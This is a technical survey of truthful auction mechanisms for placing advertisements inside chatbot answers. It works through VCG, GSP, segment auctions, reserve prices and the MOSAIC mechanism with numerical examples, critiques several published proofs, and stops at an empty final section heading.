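# Truthful auctions for advertising inside language-model answers

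## How advertising auctions work, and what changes when the advertisement is part of the answer

A company that runs a chatbot can earn money by selling mentions in its answers. For example, someone asks how a computer's processor and memory work together, and the chatbot explains this and then recommends a particular laptop. Several laptop makers would pay for that recommendation, so the company needs rules for choosing the winner and setting the price.

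Search engines have faced the same problem since the late 1990s. They solve it by running an auction each time someone types a query, and economists understand these auctions well. Since 2023, researchers have tried to apply the theory to text that large language models write. How much of it still applies depends mostly on what advertisers know when they bid.

The company does not know what a mention is worth to each advertiser, so it has to ask, and each advertiser will give whatever answer earns it the most profit. An auction is truthful if an advertiser does best by reporting its real value, whatever the others report. Economists also call such an auction "strategyproof" or "dominant-strategy incentive-compatible" (DSIC). In a truthful auction, advertisers don't need to study their rivals, and the company can treat each bid as the advertiser's real value when it decides what to show.

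### Second prices and the cost to others

The simplest truthful auction takes sealed bids for one item and sells it to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. Suppose an advertiser values a mention at 10 and the best rival bid is 8. Any bid above 8 wins at a price of 8, for a profit of 2, and any bid below 8 loses, so no bid does better than 10. If the best rival bid is 12, winning would mean a loss of 2, which a bid of 10 avoids. The advertiser's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. Choosing a bid is much harder when the winner pays its own bid, as Roughgarden (2013) points out. A bid of 10 can then never make a profit, and the advertiser has to guess what others will bid to decide how far below 10 to go.

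A truthful bidder in a second-price auction also never does worse than it would have by staying out, a guarantee called individual rationality. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) treats this guarantee as a constraint on every seller who cannot force anyone to take part.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to any choice among outcomes, such as which of several advertisements go where. Everyone reports a value for every outcome. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the loss its presence causes the others. A participant's profit then comes to:

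profit = (its real value for the outcome + the others' reported values for the outcome) − (the most the others could have had without it)

The participant's report cannot change the last bracket. The mechanism picks the outcome that maximises the participant's *reported* value plus everyone else's. If the report is honest, that sum equals the other bracket, so the mechanism maximises that bracket and no false report can make it larger.

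Truthfulness means only that a bidder cannot gain by misreporting alone. Suppose a large advertiser would pay 1 for two mentions but nothing for just one, while two small advertisers each value one mention at 0.20. If everyone reports honestly, the large advertiser wins. If both small advertisers report 1, they win instead and pay nothing, because neither one's presence reduces the total reported value the other bidders can get. Roughgarden uses a similar case to show that VCG revenue can drop to zero when a bidder joins, which leaves the mechanism open to collusion and to bidders who enter under false names.

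### One worked example

In a simple example, a page has two places for sponsored links. The upper one has a click-through rate (the probability that a user clicks) of 0.10 and the lower one 0.05. Advertisers A, B and C value a click at 10, 8 and 5.

Under VCG, A takes the upper place and B the lower. Without A, B would take the upper place and C the lower, for a combined value of 8 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.05 per showing. With A, B gets 8 × 0.05 = 0.40 and C gets nothing, so the others lose 0.65 per showing. VCG charges A for this loss. Since A receives a click on one showing in ten, it pays 6.50 per click.

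The same number follows from a result of Myerson's that does not mention harm to others at all. It applies when each bidder has a single private number, here its value for a click. If bidding more never lowers a bidder's chances, there is exactly one payment rule that makes the auction truthful, given that a bid of zero costs nothing. If bidding more can lower a bidder's chances, no payment rule will do. To find the payment, raise A's bid from zero and watch its click-through rate. At a bid of 5 A overtakes C and the rate jumps from 0 to 0.05. At 8 it overtakes B and the rate jumps by another 0.05. A pays for each jump at the bid where the jump happens: 5 × 0.05 + 8 × 0.05 = 0.65 per showing, or 6.50 per click again. (In Myerson's original setting honesty need only pay on average, when the others are honest too. Roughgarden's notes prove the stricter version.)

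Search engines mostly use the generalized second-price auction (GSP), in which each advertiser pays, per click, the bid of the advertiser one place below. In 1997 Overture, then called GoTo, began selling search advertisements by keyword and charged each advertiser its own bid per click. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) describes how advertisers kept outbidding each other by a cent and profited from owning robots that could do this quickly. Google's pay-per-click system of February 2002 removed the reason for this by using GSP, which Overture later adopted. More than 98% of Google's 2005 revenue of $6.14 billion came from GSP auctions.

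With a single place to sell, GSP and VCG are the same auction. With two places they differ, and A can do better under GSP by bidding 6 instead of 10:

| Auction | A's bid | A's place | Price per click | A's profit per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 10 | upper | 6.50 | 0.35 |
| VCG | 6 | lower | 5.00 | 0.25 |
| GSP | 10 | upper | 8.00 | 0.20 |
| GSP | 6 | lower | 5.00 | 0.25 |

Edelman and colleagues suggest that search engines keep GSP, even though it rewards misreporting, because VCG is hard to explain to advertisers and a search engine that switched would lose money until advertisers stopped shading their bids. They also show that GSP does less damage than the table suggests. Suppose advertisers adjust their bids until none of them wants to trade places with the advertiser above. One such stable outcome has the same places and payments as VCG, and in all the others the search engine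 earns at least as much. But to reach a stable outcome, advertisers need repeated auctions against the same rivals on the same keyword, and I expect far fewer of these in chatbots, where queries are long and varied. VCG has also been used commercially. Varian and Harris (2014) report in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* that Facebook was using it for its advertisements.

All of this assumes that a single number is enough to describe an advertiser. Edelman and colleagues explicitly assume that a click is worth the same in every position, and cite evidence that purchase rates differ only moderately between positions. This is plausible in search, because the link and its text are the same in every position.

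### The framework of Feizi and colleagues

*Online Advertisements with LLMs* (Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) is an early attempt to describe what an auction for chatbot answers would have to contain. For their example, the researchers asked ChatGPT 4 how a processor and memory interact, then asked it to promote "laptop L of brand B" in its reply. The new reply kept the explanation and added a sentence presenting the laptop as "optimized for this synergy".

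A search advertisement appears next to the results and doesn't change them. The platform shows the same text many times and learns from the clicks. In the laptop answer, the model writes the advertisement afresh, so that wording has no past clicks, and a clumsy sentence makes the answer itself worse. The advertiser also has to decide what a mention is worth before the model has written it. Feizi and colleagues set aside two easier cases. Advertisements outside the answer are ordinary display advertising. A paid place in a list, such as second place when a user asks for the top five smartphone brands, works much like a search slot.

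For the harder case they split the system into four modules, which run in this order once the model has its original answer:

1. *Modification.* For each candidate advertisement, someone produces a version of the answer that contains it.
2. *Bidding.* Each advertiser's bid for its version comes in.
3. *Prediction.* The platform estimates each version's click-through rate and its satisfaction rate, a number between 0 and 1 for how content the user will be with the answer.
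4. *Auction.* The platform combines bid, click-through rate and satisfaction rate into a score, shows the version with the highest score and charges its advertiser.

The satisfaction rate is the main addition to the search model, where the usual objective counts only the advertisers and the platform. One way to estimate the satisfaction rate is to measure how much the altered answer differs from the original, which assumes that the original was the best answer available. Another is to learn it from users' behaviour, such as asking for the reply again.

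They judge the design choices against a list of requirements. The answer should remain accurate, relevant and close to what the model would have written anyway, while presenting the product in a way its maker would pay for. The platform may aim for total value or for revenue, but revenue has to cover the cost of running a language model, which is higher than that of running a search engine. The auction must not noticeably delay the answer. It also has to keep spam and harmful links out of the answer and the user's data away from advertisers.

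Either the advertisers or the platform can write the altered answer. If advertisers write it, each gets the text it wants, but the platform must send every one of them the user's query, the original answer and perhaps the user's history, wait for the replies, and then check them for illegal or misleading content. Having the platform write it avoids most of these steps but gives advertisers less control. Feizi and colleagues sketch a compromise based on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents relevant to a query and a language model writes its answer from them. Advertisers would supply the documents and the platform's model would write the answer, which would require another exchange of messages.

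Bids can be static or dynamic. A static bid is a standing commitment, such as a sum per click on queries about laptops, that the platform applies without contacting the advertiser. An advertiser makes a dynamic bid after seeing the query and its own version of the answer. This lets it bid less for a weak sentence, but again exposes the user's query and adds delay. Spam is hardly a concern because the advertiser sends back only a number.

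Generating one full answer per advertiser for every query also takes a lot of computation. The platform can discard irrelevant advertisements early, or it can run the auction on a prediction of how well each advertisement would fit and generate only the winner's text, as the later segment auction does. The steps before the auction are independent of each other, so the platform can run them in parallel and let a large firm write and bid for itself while a small one relies on a standing bid. It can also drop any advertiser that takes too long. Feizi and colleagues put the usual time limit in online advertising at about 100 milliseconds.

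### When the framework is truthful

The paper names VCG and GSP as possible payment rules for the auction module but proves nothing about either. Whether an auction in this framework is truthful therefore depends on how someone implements the modules.

A truthful price does exist in the simplest version, where the platform writes all the text, each advertiser values a click at a fixed amount whatever the text says, and the platform works out the click-through and satisfaction rates without looking at the bids. Each advertiser's score is bid × click-through rate × satisfaction rate, and the highest score wins. A laptop maker bids 4 per click, and its version of the answer has a click-through rate of 0.05 and a satisfaction rate of 0.6, for a score of 0.12. A seller of memory chips bids 3, with rates of 0.04 and 0.9, for a score of 0.108. The laptop maker wins and should pay the lowest bid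 at which it would still have won, which is 0.108 / (0.05 × 0.6) = 3.60 per click.

A higher bid raises the score, so bidding more never lowers an advertiser's chances, and by Myerson's result, this threshold is the only truthful price. Neither the laptop maker nor the memory seller can gain by misstating what a click is worth to it. The laptop maker cannot change the 3.60 by bidding differently, and it wants to win exactly when a click is worth more than 3.60. The memory seller would have to bid above 3.33 to win and would then pay 3.33 for clicks worth 3. Edelman and colleagues describe a price of the same form in Google's version of GSP, which ranks advertisers by bid times quality score and charges each one the smallest amount that keeps its place. This rule is truthful when there is only one place to sell.

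The auction stays truthful even when the predictions are wrong. The wrong advertisement may win, but an advertiser cannot gain from a false bid if it has no influence over the errors.

This differs slightly from VCG. Applied to the advertisers alone, VCG would ignore satisfaction, compare 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 with 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, and charge the laptop maker 2.40 per click. The extra 1.20 the laptop maker pays here is a penalty for a version of the answer that users like less. If that version's satisfaction rate fell below 0.54, the laptop maker would lose the place to an advertiser with a lower total value. A platform that wanted to use VCG itself could put a money value on the user's satisfaction and add it to bid × click-through rate. This would treat the user as another participant, whose value the platform reports.

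So far every advertiser has cared only about clicks, but suppose the laptop maker also cares about wording. A click is worth 6 to it after a flattering sentence and 2 after a clumsy one. The two are equally likely, and the laptop maker has to place a static bid before the model writes anything. Both versions have a click-through rate of 0.05, but the satisfaction rate is 0.7 for the flattering version and 0.6 for the clumsy one. Against a rival score of 0.105, the threshold price is 3.00 for the flattering version and 3.50 for the clumsy one.

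The obvious honest bid is the average value, 4. It wins with both sentences, gaining 0.15 per showing on the flattering one and losing 0.075 on the clumsy one. A bid of 3.20 wins only with the flattering sentence and raises the average profit from 0.0375 to 0.075. But if the rival's score were 0.1155, the prices would be 3.30 and 3.85, so a bid of 3.20 would never win and a bid of 4 would again make a profit. The best bid therefore depends on the rival, which a truthful auction is meant to prevent, and the bidder has no single real value to report.

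Dynamic bidding fixes this when the platform writes the text. Once the advertiser has read its version, it again has a single value for a click on that version, so the threshold price works for that query. The drawbacks are the loss of privacy and the delay. A fix with smaller drawbacks might come from an idea that Feizi and colleagues raise for other reasons, a standing contract under which the bid falls as the altered answer moves further from the original. Myerson's result applies again if an advertiser's value is one private number multiplied by a factor the platform can compute, but I doubt that many advertisers' feelings about wording follow such a formula.

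Dynamic bids do not help once the advertiser writes the text itself, because it then chooses a text as well as a bid. Suppose the laptop maker again values every click at 4 and faces a rival score of 0.108. With a pushy text that has a click-through rate of 0.05 and a satisfaction rate of 0.6, it pays 3.60 per click and makes a profit of 0.02 per showing. With a milder text that has rates of 0.045 and 0.8, it pays 3.00 per click and makes 0.045 per showing. Against a weak rival with a score of 0.012, the pushy text is more profitable, making 0.18 per showing compared with 0.165 for the milder one. A bid of 4 is still best for either text, but the best text depends on the competition. The advertiser can also choose phrases that raise the predicted satisfaction rate without pleasing anyone. This lets it influence the platform's prediction errors, so the earlier reassurance about wrong predictions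 no longer holds.

To place several advertisements in one answer, Feizi and colleagues suggest running the whole procedure once per paragraph. But a sequence of truthful auctions is not, in general, truthful as a whole, as Roughgarden shows for successive second-price auctions. Suppose two equally good mentions are sold in turn, and A, B and C from the earlier example each want one, valuing it at 10, 8 and 5 respectively. If A bids honestly in the first round, it wins and pays 8, but if it sits that round out, B wins and leaves, and A gets the second mention for 5.

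All these calculations also assume that an advertiser wants to maximize the difference between value and payment on each query. Feizi and colleagues expect many advertisers to hand their bidding to software with an instruction such as "as many clicks as possible for $100 a day". Myerson's result does not cover the reasons a bidder with a budget has to misreport its value.

In principle, VCG can handle advertisers who care about wording, because each can report a separate value for every possible answer. But that would require too many reports. Roughgarden counts about a million possible bundles for each bidder to value when only 20 items are for sale, and a question about computer memory has far more possible answers than that. The token auction avoids this problem by having advertisers bid as the model produces each word or fragment of a word, and MOSAIC avoids it by accepting a scoring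 function that rates whole answers. In the segment auction, each advertiser reports only its value for a click.

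## The segment auction: selling places in a retrieval-augmented answer

*Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) describes an auction that picks the winner first, so the language model writes text only for that advertiser instead of writing an answer for every one. The selection method comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which in its original form draws a document at random, with better matches to the query more likely to be drawn. The segment auction draws an advertisement in the same way, except that a higher bid also improves the odds.

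A segment is the unit of text for which the platform holds one auction: a sentence, a paragraph or the whole answer. Each auction has five steps:

1. The retriever, which matches documents to queries, gives each advertisement i a relevance score q_i.
2. Each advertiser bids an amount b_i per click.
3. The platform multiplies q_i × b_i by a random number, drawn separately for each advertisement.
4. The advertisement with the highest product wins, and the model writes the segment around it.
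5. For each click, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

The random number is e^ε, where ε follows a Gumbel distribution. Its inverse then follows an exponential distribution, which describes waiting times such as the time until the next phone call. Picking the highest product therefore amounts to a race in which advertisement i takes 1/(q_i b_i) on average to finish. In such a race, each contestant's chance of finishing first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates:

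chance that i wins = q_i b_i / Σ_j q_j b_j

In the paper's main example, a user asks for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and four invented companies bid:

| Advertiser | Bid | Relevance | Bid × relevance | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookHaven (online bookshop) | 3 | 0.87 | 2.61 | 0.54 |
| Velora (electronics) | 3 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 0.22 |
| MassMart (bulk retailer) | 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
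| EspressoEdge (coffee shops) | 2 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

Suppose the random multipliers are 0.8 for BookHaven, 2.5 for Velora and 1 for the other two. BookHaven scores 2.09 and Velora 2.70, so Velora wins and pays 2.09 / (0.36 × 2.5) = 2.32 per click. Once the platform has drawn the noise, this is an ordinary second-price auction with fixed weights. Honest bidding is best for every draw, so an advertiser would gain nothing from knowing the noise in advance. A truthful winner also never pays more than its value.

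Averaging over the noise gives a formula for what an advertiser should expect to pay. Writing w for the sum of the other advertisers' q_j b_j:

expected payment = (w / q_i) × [ ln((q_i b_i + w) / w) − q_i b_i / (q_i b_i + w) ]

By Myerson's result, any truthful auction with the same chances of winning must charge this much on average, apart from a constant. For BookHaven, w is 2.22 and the payment is about 0.60 for each reader who would click its advertisement if shown it. Only 54% of those readers see it, so BookHaven, which bid 3, pays about 1.12 per actual click. Its profit is 3 × 0.54 − 0.60 = 1.02 for each reader who would click if shown the advertisement. A bid of 1.50 would reduce the profit to 0.88, and a bid of 6 would reduce it to 0.81.

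### What the auction maximizes

VCG would give BookHaven every segment, because its value of 2.61 is the highest, and would charge it 1.08 / 0.87 = 1.24 per click. The segment auction gives nearly half of the segments to advertisers with lower values, so its total value averages 1.79, or 68% of what VCG achieves.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that it maximizes something else, which they call logarithmic social welfare. If x_i is the chance that advertisement i wins and v_i its value for a click, the two objectives are:

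VCG: Σ v_i q_i x_i

Segment auction: Σ v_i q_i log x_i

With the logarithm, increasing x_i raises the objective at a rate of v_i q_i / x_i. At the maximum, this rate must be the same for all advertisements, so the chances are proportional to v_i q_i, as in the auction. The logarithm also falls without limit as x_i approaches zero, so every advertisement with positive value and relevance gets some chance.

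The paper presents this as a balance between efficiency and fairness, but the fairness is towards advertisers, and it gives a coffee chain 11% of the sentences in an answer about novels. The objective is also a weak argument for the auction, because the researchers started from RAG's method of drawing documents and then looked for an objective that this method maximizes.

### What the proof leaves open

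The proof only rules out gains from false bids. It takes the text of each advertisement as given, but advertisers write that text, and the relevance score depends on it. Suppose Velora rewrites its description so that its score doubles to 0.72 while readers remain just as likely to click. Its chance of winning rises from 0.22 to 0.37, and its average price per click falls from 1.37 to 1.27, because a higher score lowers the bid needed to win. Advertisers can automate this rewriting, and *Rewrite-to-Rank* (2025) includes a prompt for having a language model rewrite an advertisement to improve its retrieval ranking.

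The paper also assumes that relevance scores are proportional to click-through rates. When the scores are wrong, truthful bidding is still the best strategy, but the auction chooses advertisements less well. In the paper's experiment, the score was the similarity between numerical representations (embeddings) of the query and the advertisement, which is a crude guide to what people want. *LERA* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that this method picked the right advertiser for only about 63% of 240 test queries, many of which mentioned one product and then asked for another. *LERA*'s own auction uses embeddings to make a shortlist, then has the language model score the shortlist and a no-advertisement option. It picked correctly in 95% to 99% of cases.

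A third assumption is that the result of one segment does not affect relevance in the next. If it does, finding the best sequence of advertisements means checking every possible sequence, and an appendix to the paper shows only that the auction makes the best choice for the next segment, given the text so far. The appendix does not discuss bidding, but advertisers would have an incentive to misreport. Suppose there are two segments, and readers who have already seen BookHaven in the first are half as likely to click it in the second. Winning the first segment would then reduce BookHaven's later profit by about 0.70, so it should bid 2.30 there instead of 3. Winning an early segment can also help an advertiser later. In one of the paper's sample answers, Velora won the first sentence and BookHaven the second, but GPT-4 mentioned Velora again in BookHaven's sentence, which gave Velora a free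 advertisement.

The theory allows the same advertisement to win several segments. The experiment also included a version in which each advertisement could win only once. That version should give bidders a reason to bid below their true value, as in the successive second-price auctions that Roughgarden discusses. In the bookshop example, suppose BookHaven places one standing bid for three sentences, the others bid honestly and relevance stays the same. BookHaven then earns 1.91 in total, in the same units as before, if it bids its true value of 3, and 2.16, or 13% more, if it bids 1.50.

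### Several advertisements in one segment

The paper gives two methods for placing k advertisements in one segment. The simpler one uses the same noisy scores, and the k highest win. Each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The model then places the winners' mentions within the segment.

Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, object that this version has no formal guarantee of truthfulness. The segment-auction paper proves only a formula for the winning chances. But if an advertisement's click-through rate is unaffected by its neighbours, truthfulness follows from the same argument as before. It also holds under some influence from neighbours. For a given draw of the noise, if BookHaven is one of three winners, the other two are always its two highest-scoring rivals, whatever BookHaven bid. Its bid decides whether it gets in, but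 not whom it appears with or what it pays. The argument fails if the order of the scores influences the text, for example because the prompt lists the highest scorer first. Han and Dai's stronger objection is that the method does not maximize total value, because it ignores which advertisements go well together.

The paper's other method, the combinatorial segment auction, takes this into account. It estimates a separate click-through rate for each advertisement in each possible set, totals the value of the advertisements in each set, multiplies that total by noise drawn for the set, and charges the winners VCG prices. This takes a lot of computation, because choosing 3 of 11 advertisements requires 495 estimates instead of 11, and choosing 3 of 100 requires 485,100.

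Hajiaghayi and colleagues state that this auction is truthful because the prices are VCG prices. That would be correct without the noise, but their proof does not account for the fact that the noise changes a set's score without changing the clicks its members receive. In an extreme example, two of three advertisements will appear. Advertisements 1 and 2 each have a click-through rate of 0.10 when shown together. Advertisement 3 gets no clicks, and when shown with it, advertisement 1 has a rate of 0.01 and advertisement 2 a rate of zero. Advertiser 2 bids 10. If advertiser 1 bids zero, only the pair of 1 and 2 has a positive score, so advertisement 1 gets a click 10% of the time. If advertiser 1 bids 10, the pair of 1 and 3 also has a positive score and sometimes wins, so advertisement 1 gets a click only 9.6% of the time. Because a higher bid can reduce an advertiser's clicks, Myerson's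 result implies that no payment rule can make the auction truthful.

The same example produces a negative price. Without advertiser 1, the platform would have to show advertisements 2 and 3, which nobody clicks. Advertiser 1's presence is therefore worth 1 per showing to advertiser 2, and the platform would pay advertiser 1 that amount, which comes to 10 for each click it gets. The paper suggests rounding negative prices up to zero, but the rounded prices are no longer VCG prices.

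Neighbours matter even more when the platform also chooses which advertisement goes in which passage. *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2025) gives each pairing of advertisement and passage its own click-through rate and shows that VCG is truthful if the platform can find the best assignment exactly. Finding it is practical if readers compare all the advertisements at once. If they read from the top and stop at their first click, no fast exact method is known, and under an approximate method an advertiser who raises its bid may be placed behind a rival as a result.

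*Truthful by Omission* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) and *A Truthful-in-Expectation 2-Approximation for Pair-Specific Cascade Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Gao and Cai, October 2026) solve this by leaving out some advertisements at random. Suppose two advertisements each have a click-through rate of one half when seen. *Truthful by Omission* keeps the upper advertisement half the time and the lower one two-thirds of the time, so each gets a click with probability one quarter, whichever is placed first. Both auctions achieve at least half of the best possible total value. They are truthful on average over the random omissions, which is a weaker guarantee than the single-advertisement segment auction offers.

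### The 2024 experiment

Hajiaghayi and colleagues tested their auctions with GPT-4 on the *Mockingbird* query, in three scenarios with 500 trials each. Every answer had three sentences. The bids were fixed, so the experiment didn't test how advertisers would behave. In the bookshop scenario, revenue (as a share of the maximum possible) was 0.371 with one auction per sentence and repeats allowed, 0.333 without repeats, and 0.238 with a single auction for three advertisements at once.

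The joint auction earned so little mainly because four advertisers were competing for three places, so the weakest one set the price for the other three. With eleven advertisers, it earned 0.453, nearly as much as the 0.482 from separate auctions with repeats. The revenue figures also add up prices per click without accounting for how many clicks each advertisement would get. This favours a baseline that ignored relevance, which had the highest revenue in the bookshop scenario, at 0.379. When expected payments are weighted by relevance, the segment auction earns more than the baseline, at about 0.70 per sentence against 0.59.

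The joint auction produced slightly better text, measured by similarity to answers without advertisements. It scored 0.715, compared with 0.700 for separate auctions with repeats and 0.671 for adding the advertisements at the end. It probably did better because the model could answer the question in the first sentence and mention two companies together later.

### Letting the unsponsored answer compete

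In all of these versions an advertisement always wins, even if none of them fits the query. Han and Dai change this by entering unsponsored text, such as a Wikipedia page, as another candidate. This text has a relevance score q_0 and a value f(q_0), which the platform chooses. An advertisement may compete only if q_i b_i is at least f(q_0), which gives each advertiser its own reserve price, the lowest bid at which its advertisement may appear at all:

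reserve price = f(q_0) / q_i

In Han and Dai's main example, a user asks what to visit in Hawaii. The unsponsored text has a relevance q_0 of 0.80, and they set f(q_0) = 2 × q_0^0.8, which is about 1.67.

| Advertiser | Bid | Relevance | Reserve price | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SunWing (airline) | 3 | 0.62 | 2.70 | yes |
| TropicStay (holiday rentals) | 3 | 0.67 | 2.50 | yes |
| WanderBite (restaurant app) | 2 | 0.61 | 2.74 | no |
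| GridPower (power banks) | 1 | 0.59 | 2.84 | no |
| NovaSkin (skincare) | 2 | 0.49 | 3.41 | no |

The reserve requires a less relevant ad to bid more but doesn't exclude it. NovaSkin, for example, could get in by bidding 3.50. WanderBite is almost as relevant as SunWing and fails only because it bid less.

For one advertisement per segment, the platform then sets the chances of the remaining candidates. It maximizes total value minus a penalty, a constant λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far these chances are from those that relevance alone would give. The solution multiplies each candidate's relevance by a factor that grows exponentially with its value. With λ = 1, as in the experiment, the bids have little effect at this stage. SunWing, TropicStay and the unsponsored text have chances of about 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35 for the first sentence, compared with 0.30, 0.32 and 0.38 from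 relevance alone.

The auction is truthful because a higher bid never lowers an advertiser's chance of winning and the payment follows Myerson's formula, starting from the reserve price. Apart from the screening, it is close to VCG, with the penalty treated as another participant. Han and Dai also suggest lowering the payment by a constant so that every admitted advertiser makes a profit. That would break truthfulness, because an advertiser whose value is just below its reserve could then gain by overbidding to get in.

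They compared their auctions with those of Hajiaghayi and colleagues over 100 trials per scenario. For Hawaii the averages were as follows, with an added column that multiplies revenue per advertisement by the number of advertisements:

| Auction | Revenue per ad | Ads per answer | Approximate total revenue | Total value | Relevance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve price, repeats allowed | 1.64 | 2.15 | 3.53 | 5.90 | 2.17 | 0.02 |
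| Reserve price, no repeats | 1.63 | 1.67 | 2.72 | 5.42 | 2.12 | 0.01 |
| Reserve price, joint | 1.07 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 5.99 | 2.27 | – |
| Segment auction, repeats allowed | 1.13 | 3.00 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 1.97 | 0.18 |
| Segment auction, no repeats | 1.06 | 3.00 | 3.18 | 4.48 | 1.84 | 0.19 |
| Segment auction, joint | 0.88 | 3.00 | 2.64 | 4.46 | 1.82 | – |

The new auctions earn more per advertisement but show fewer of them, and only the version with repeats earns more in total. The higher revenue per advertisement is largely due to the choice of f. For example, SunWing would pay about 2.71 per click in the first sentence, one cent more than its reserve price. A smaller f would lead to lower prices and more advertisements. Han and Dai suggest learning f from users' behaviour, which would make the comparison more informative.

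They also report that their answers were closer to the advertisement-free ones in every scenario. This is plausible but unsurprising, since some sentences in their answers contain no advertisement.

Their joint auction applies a reserve price in the same way, with f(q_0) = 1.5 × q_0^0.8, and then chooses the best set of admitted advertisements and unsponsored text at VCG prices. Han and Dai state that it is truthful, but their proof treats the list of admitted advertisers as fixed, although each advertiser's own bid determines whether it is admitted. The VCG price can also be lower than the reserve. In the Hawaii experiment, the auction collected 1.07 per advertisement, or roughly 1.50 per click, but would have collected at least 1.25 per advertisement if winners had paid their reserve prices. Suppose SunWing valued a click at 1.80. Its reserve price would be 2.02, so an honest bid would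 keep it out, while a bid of 3 would get it in at a price below its value. The platform could remove this incentive to overbid by never charging a winner less than its reserve price.

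## MOSAIC: selling influence over the whole answer

An advertiser in the segment auction cannot offer more for a warm recommendation than for a passing mention, or ask to be kept away from a rival's name. Two other proposals let advertisers pay to influence the wording, and both can use a language model to represent what each advertiser wants.

### The token auction

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, draws one and repeats. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposed an auction in which each advertiser supplies its own model and a single bid, and the platform mixes the models' probabilities before each draw. Under one of the paper's mixing rules, each model's weight is its share of the total bids. As one of two advertisers raises its bid, the text gradually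 shifts from promoting its rival to promoting both, and then to promoting the bidder. The payment is modelled on a second-price auction and depends on the critical bid at which the outcome switches from a token the advertiser likes less to one it likes more.

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, raise three objections to auctioning an answer token by token. An advertiser might pay for every word of a sentence recommending cheap flights to Hawaii, then lose the auction for the token that names the company to book with. Its total payment also grows with the length of the text. And it may gain by misreporting its model.

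The last problem arises when an advertiser supplies a dishonest model. Suppose an advertiser wants its brand name to come next with probability 0.6, and a rival with an equal bid supplies a model that gives the name a probability of 0.2. If both models are honest, the mixed probability is 0.4. If the advertiser instead supplies a model that always writes its name, the mixed probability is 0.6, which is what it wanted. It may have to pay more, but the payment rule only guards against false bids. Dütting and colleagues assume honest models because they think it impractical for an advertiser to steer a whole text by distorting single tokens.

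### How MOSAIC chooses an answer

MOSAIC, the mechanism that Soumalias and colleagues propose instead, holds one auction for the complete reply. Each advertiser reports a reward, meaning its value for a reply, and may report any reward for any reply. The platform wants high rewards without moving far from the reference model, which is the language model as it would answer without advertisers. Its target is:

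expected total reward − τ × KL divergence from the reference model

The platform sets τ, and a higher τ keeps answers closer to the reference model. The best solution gives each reply a chance proportional to its chance under the reference model multiplied by e^(total reward / τ). Nobody can calculate this for every possible text, so MOSAIC approximates it:

1. The platform generates M candidate replies, using a model with instructions to mention the advertisers.
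2. Each advertiser reports its reward for each candidate, or supplies a function or model that computes it.
3. Each candidate gets a weight of e^(total reward / τ) × (its probability under the reference model / its probability under the generating model).
4. The platform draws one candidate, with chances proportional to the weights, and shows it to the user.

The last factor in step 3 corrects for the instructions. If they make a reply 100 times as likely as under the reference model, its weight falls by a factor of 100, and it needs a total reward of 4.6τ to offset this. (One formula in the paper's main text puts this correction outside the exponential, apparently by mistake, since the algorithm and the proof put it inside.) Candidates generated from the reference model would give advertisers little to choose from, because that model almost never mentions a particular brand. As M grows,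 the chances approach the ideal ones, with an error that shrinks like 1/√M.

### Why the payments are VCG payments

Soumalias and colleagues reject VCG because it requires the exact optimum over all texts, and VCG prices combined with an approximate optimum are not generally truthful. They instead use Jean-Charles Rochet's extension of Myerson's condition to bidders who report many numbers. In MOSAIC, when an advertiser's reward for a candidate rises slightly, the advertiser's expected profit must rise at a rate equal to that candidate's chance of winning. This condition determines the payments up to a constant.

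Without an adjustment to the constant, every honest advertiser would get the same expected profit, even a VPN company that joins an auction about music lessons. Soumalias and colleagues therefore add an offset to each payment so that an advertiser with zero reward for every candidate answer pays nothing and gains nothing.

Their objection to VCG is correct for the set of all texts. But once the platform has generated the M candidates, it only has to choose a lottery over them, and it can do that exactly. Let q_j be candidate j's chance if every reported reward were zero, p_j its actual chance and R_j its total reported reward. Of all possible lotteries over the candidates, MOSAIC's p is the one that maximizes:

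Σ p_j R_j − τ × KL(p‖q)

The maximum is τ ln Σ q_j e^(R_j/τ). Now treat the second term as the value of one more participant, who wants the lottery to stay close to q. Under VCG, advertiser i then also pays for the loss it causes this participant. Writing R_j^(−i) for the total without advertiser i, an honest advertiser's profit is:

profit = τ ln Σ q_j e^(R_j/τ) − τ ln Σ q_j e^(R_j^(−i)/τ)

This is the same profit that the Rochet payments give after the offset, so MOSAIC is a VCG mechanism on any fixed set of candidates.

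The general result is older, although Soumalias and colleagues do not describe it this way. Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, study a rule that picks each outcome with a probability that grows exponentially with its total reported value. Its randomness makes it hard to infer any one bidder's value from the outcome. They show that the rule maximizes total value minus a multiple of the KL divergence from a given starting distribution, and that suitable payments make it truthful. They also note that Rochet's theorem gives the same result. Their rule is the same as MOSAIC's when the starting distribution is q and the multiple is τ, although they assume that all values lie between 0 and 1. As τ approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary VCG.

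*Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) states the interpretation directly for a uniform starting distribution. The payments are VCG payments in a game with an additional player "who cares only about entropy", meaning how evenly the lottery spreads its chances. A later survey, *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024), calls the rule the "Exponential VCG Mechanism". *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) uses the same kind of payments when several groups pay to influence the training of one model, and allows distance measures other than KL divergence.

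### An example with two replies

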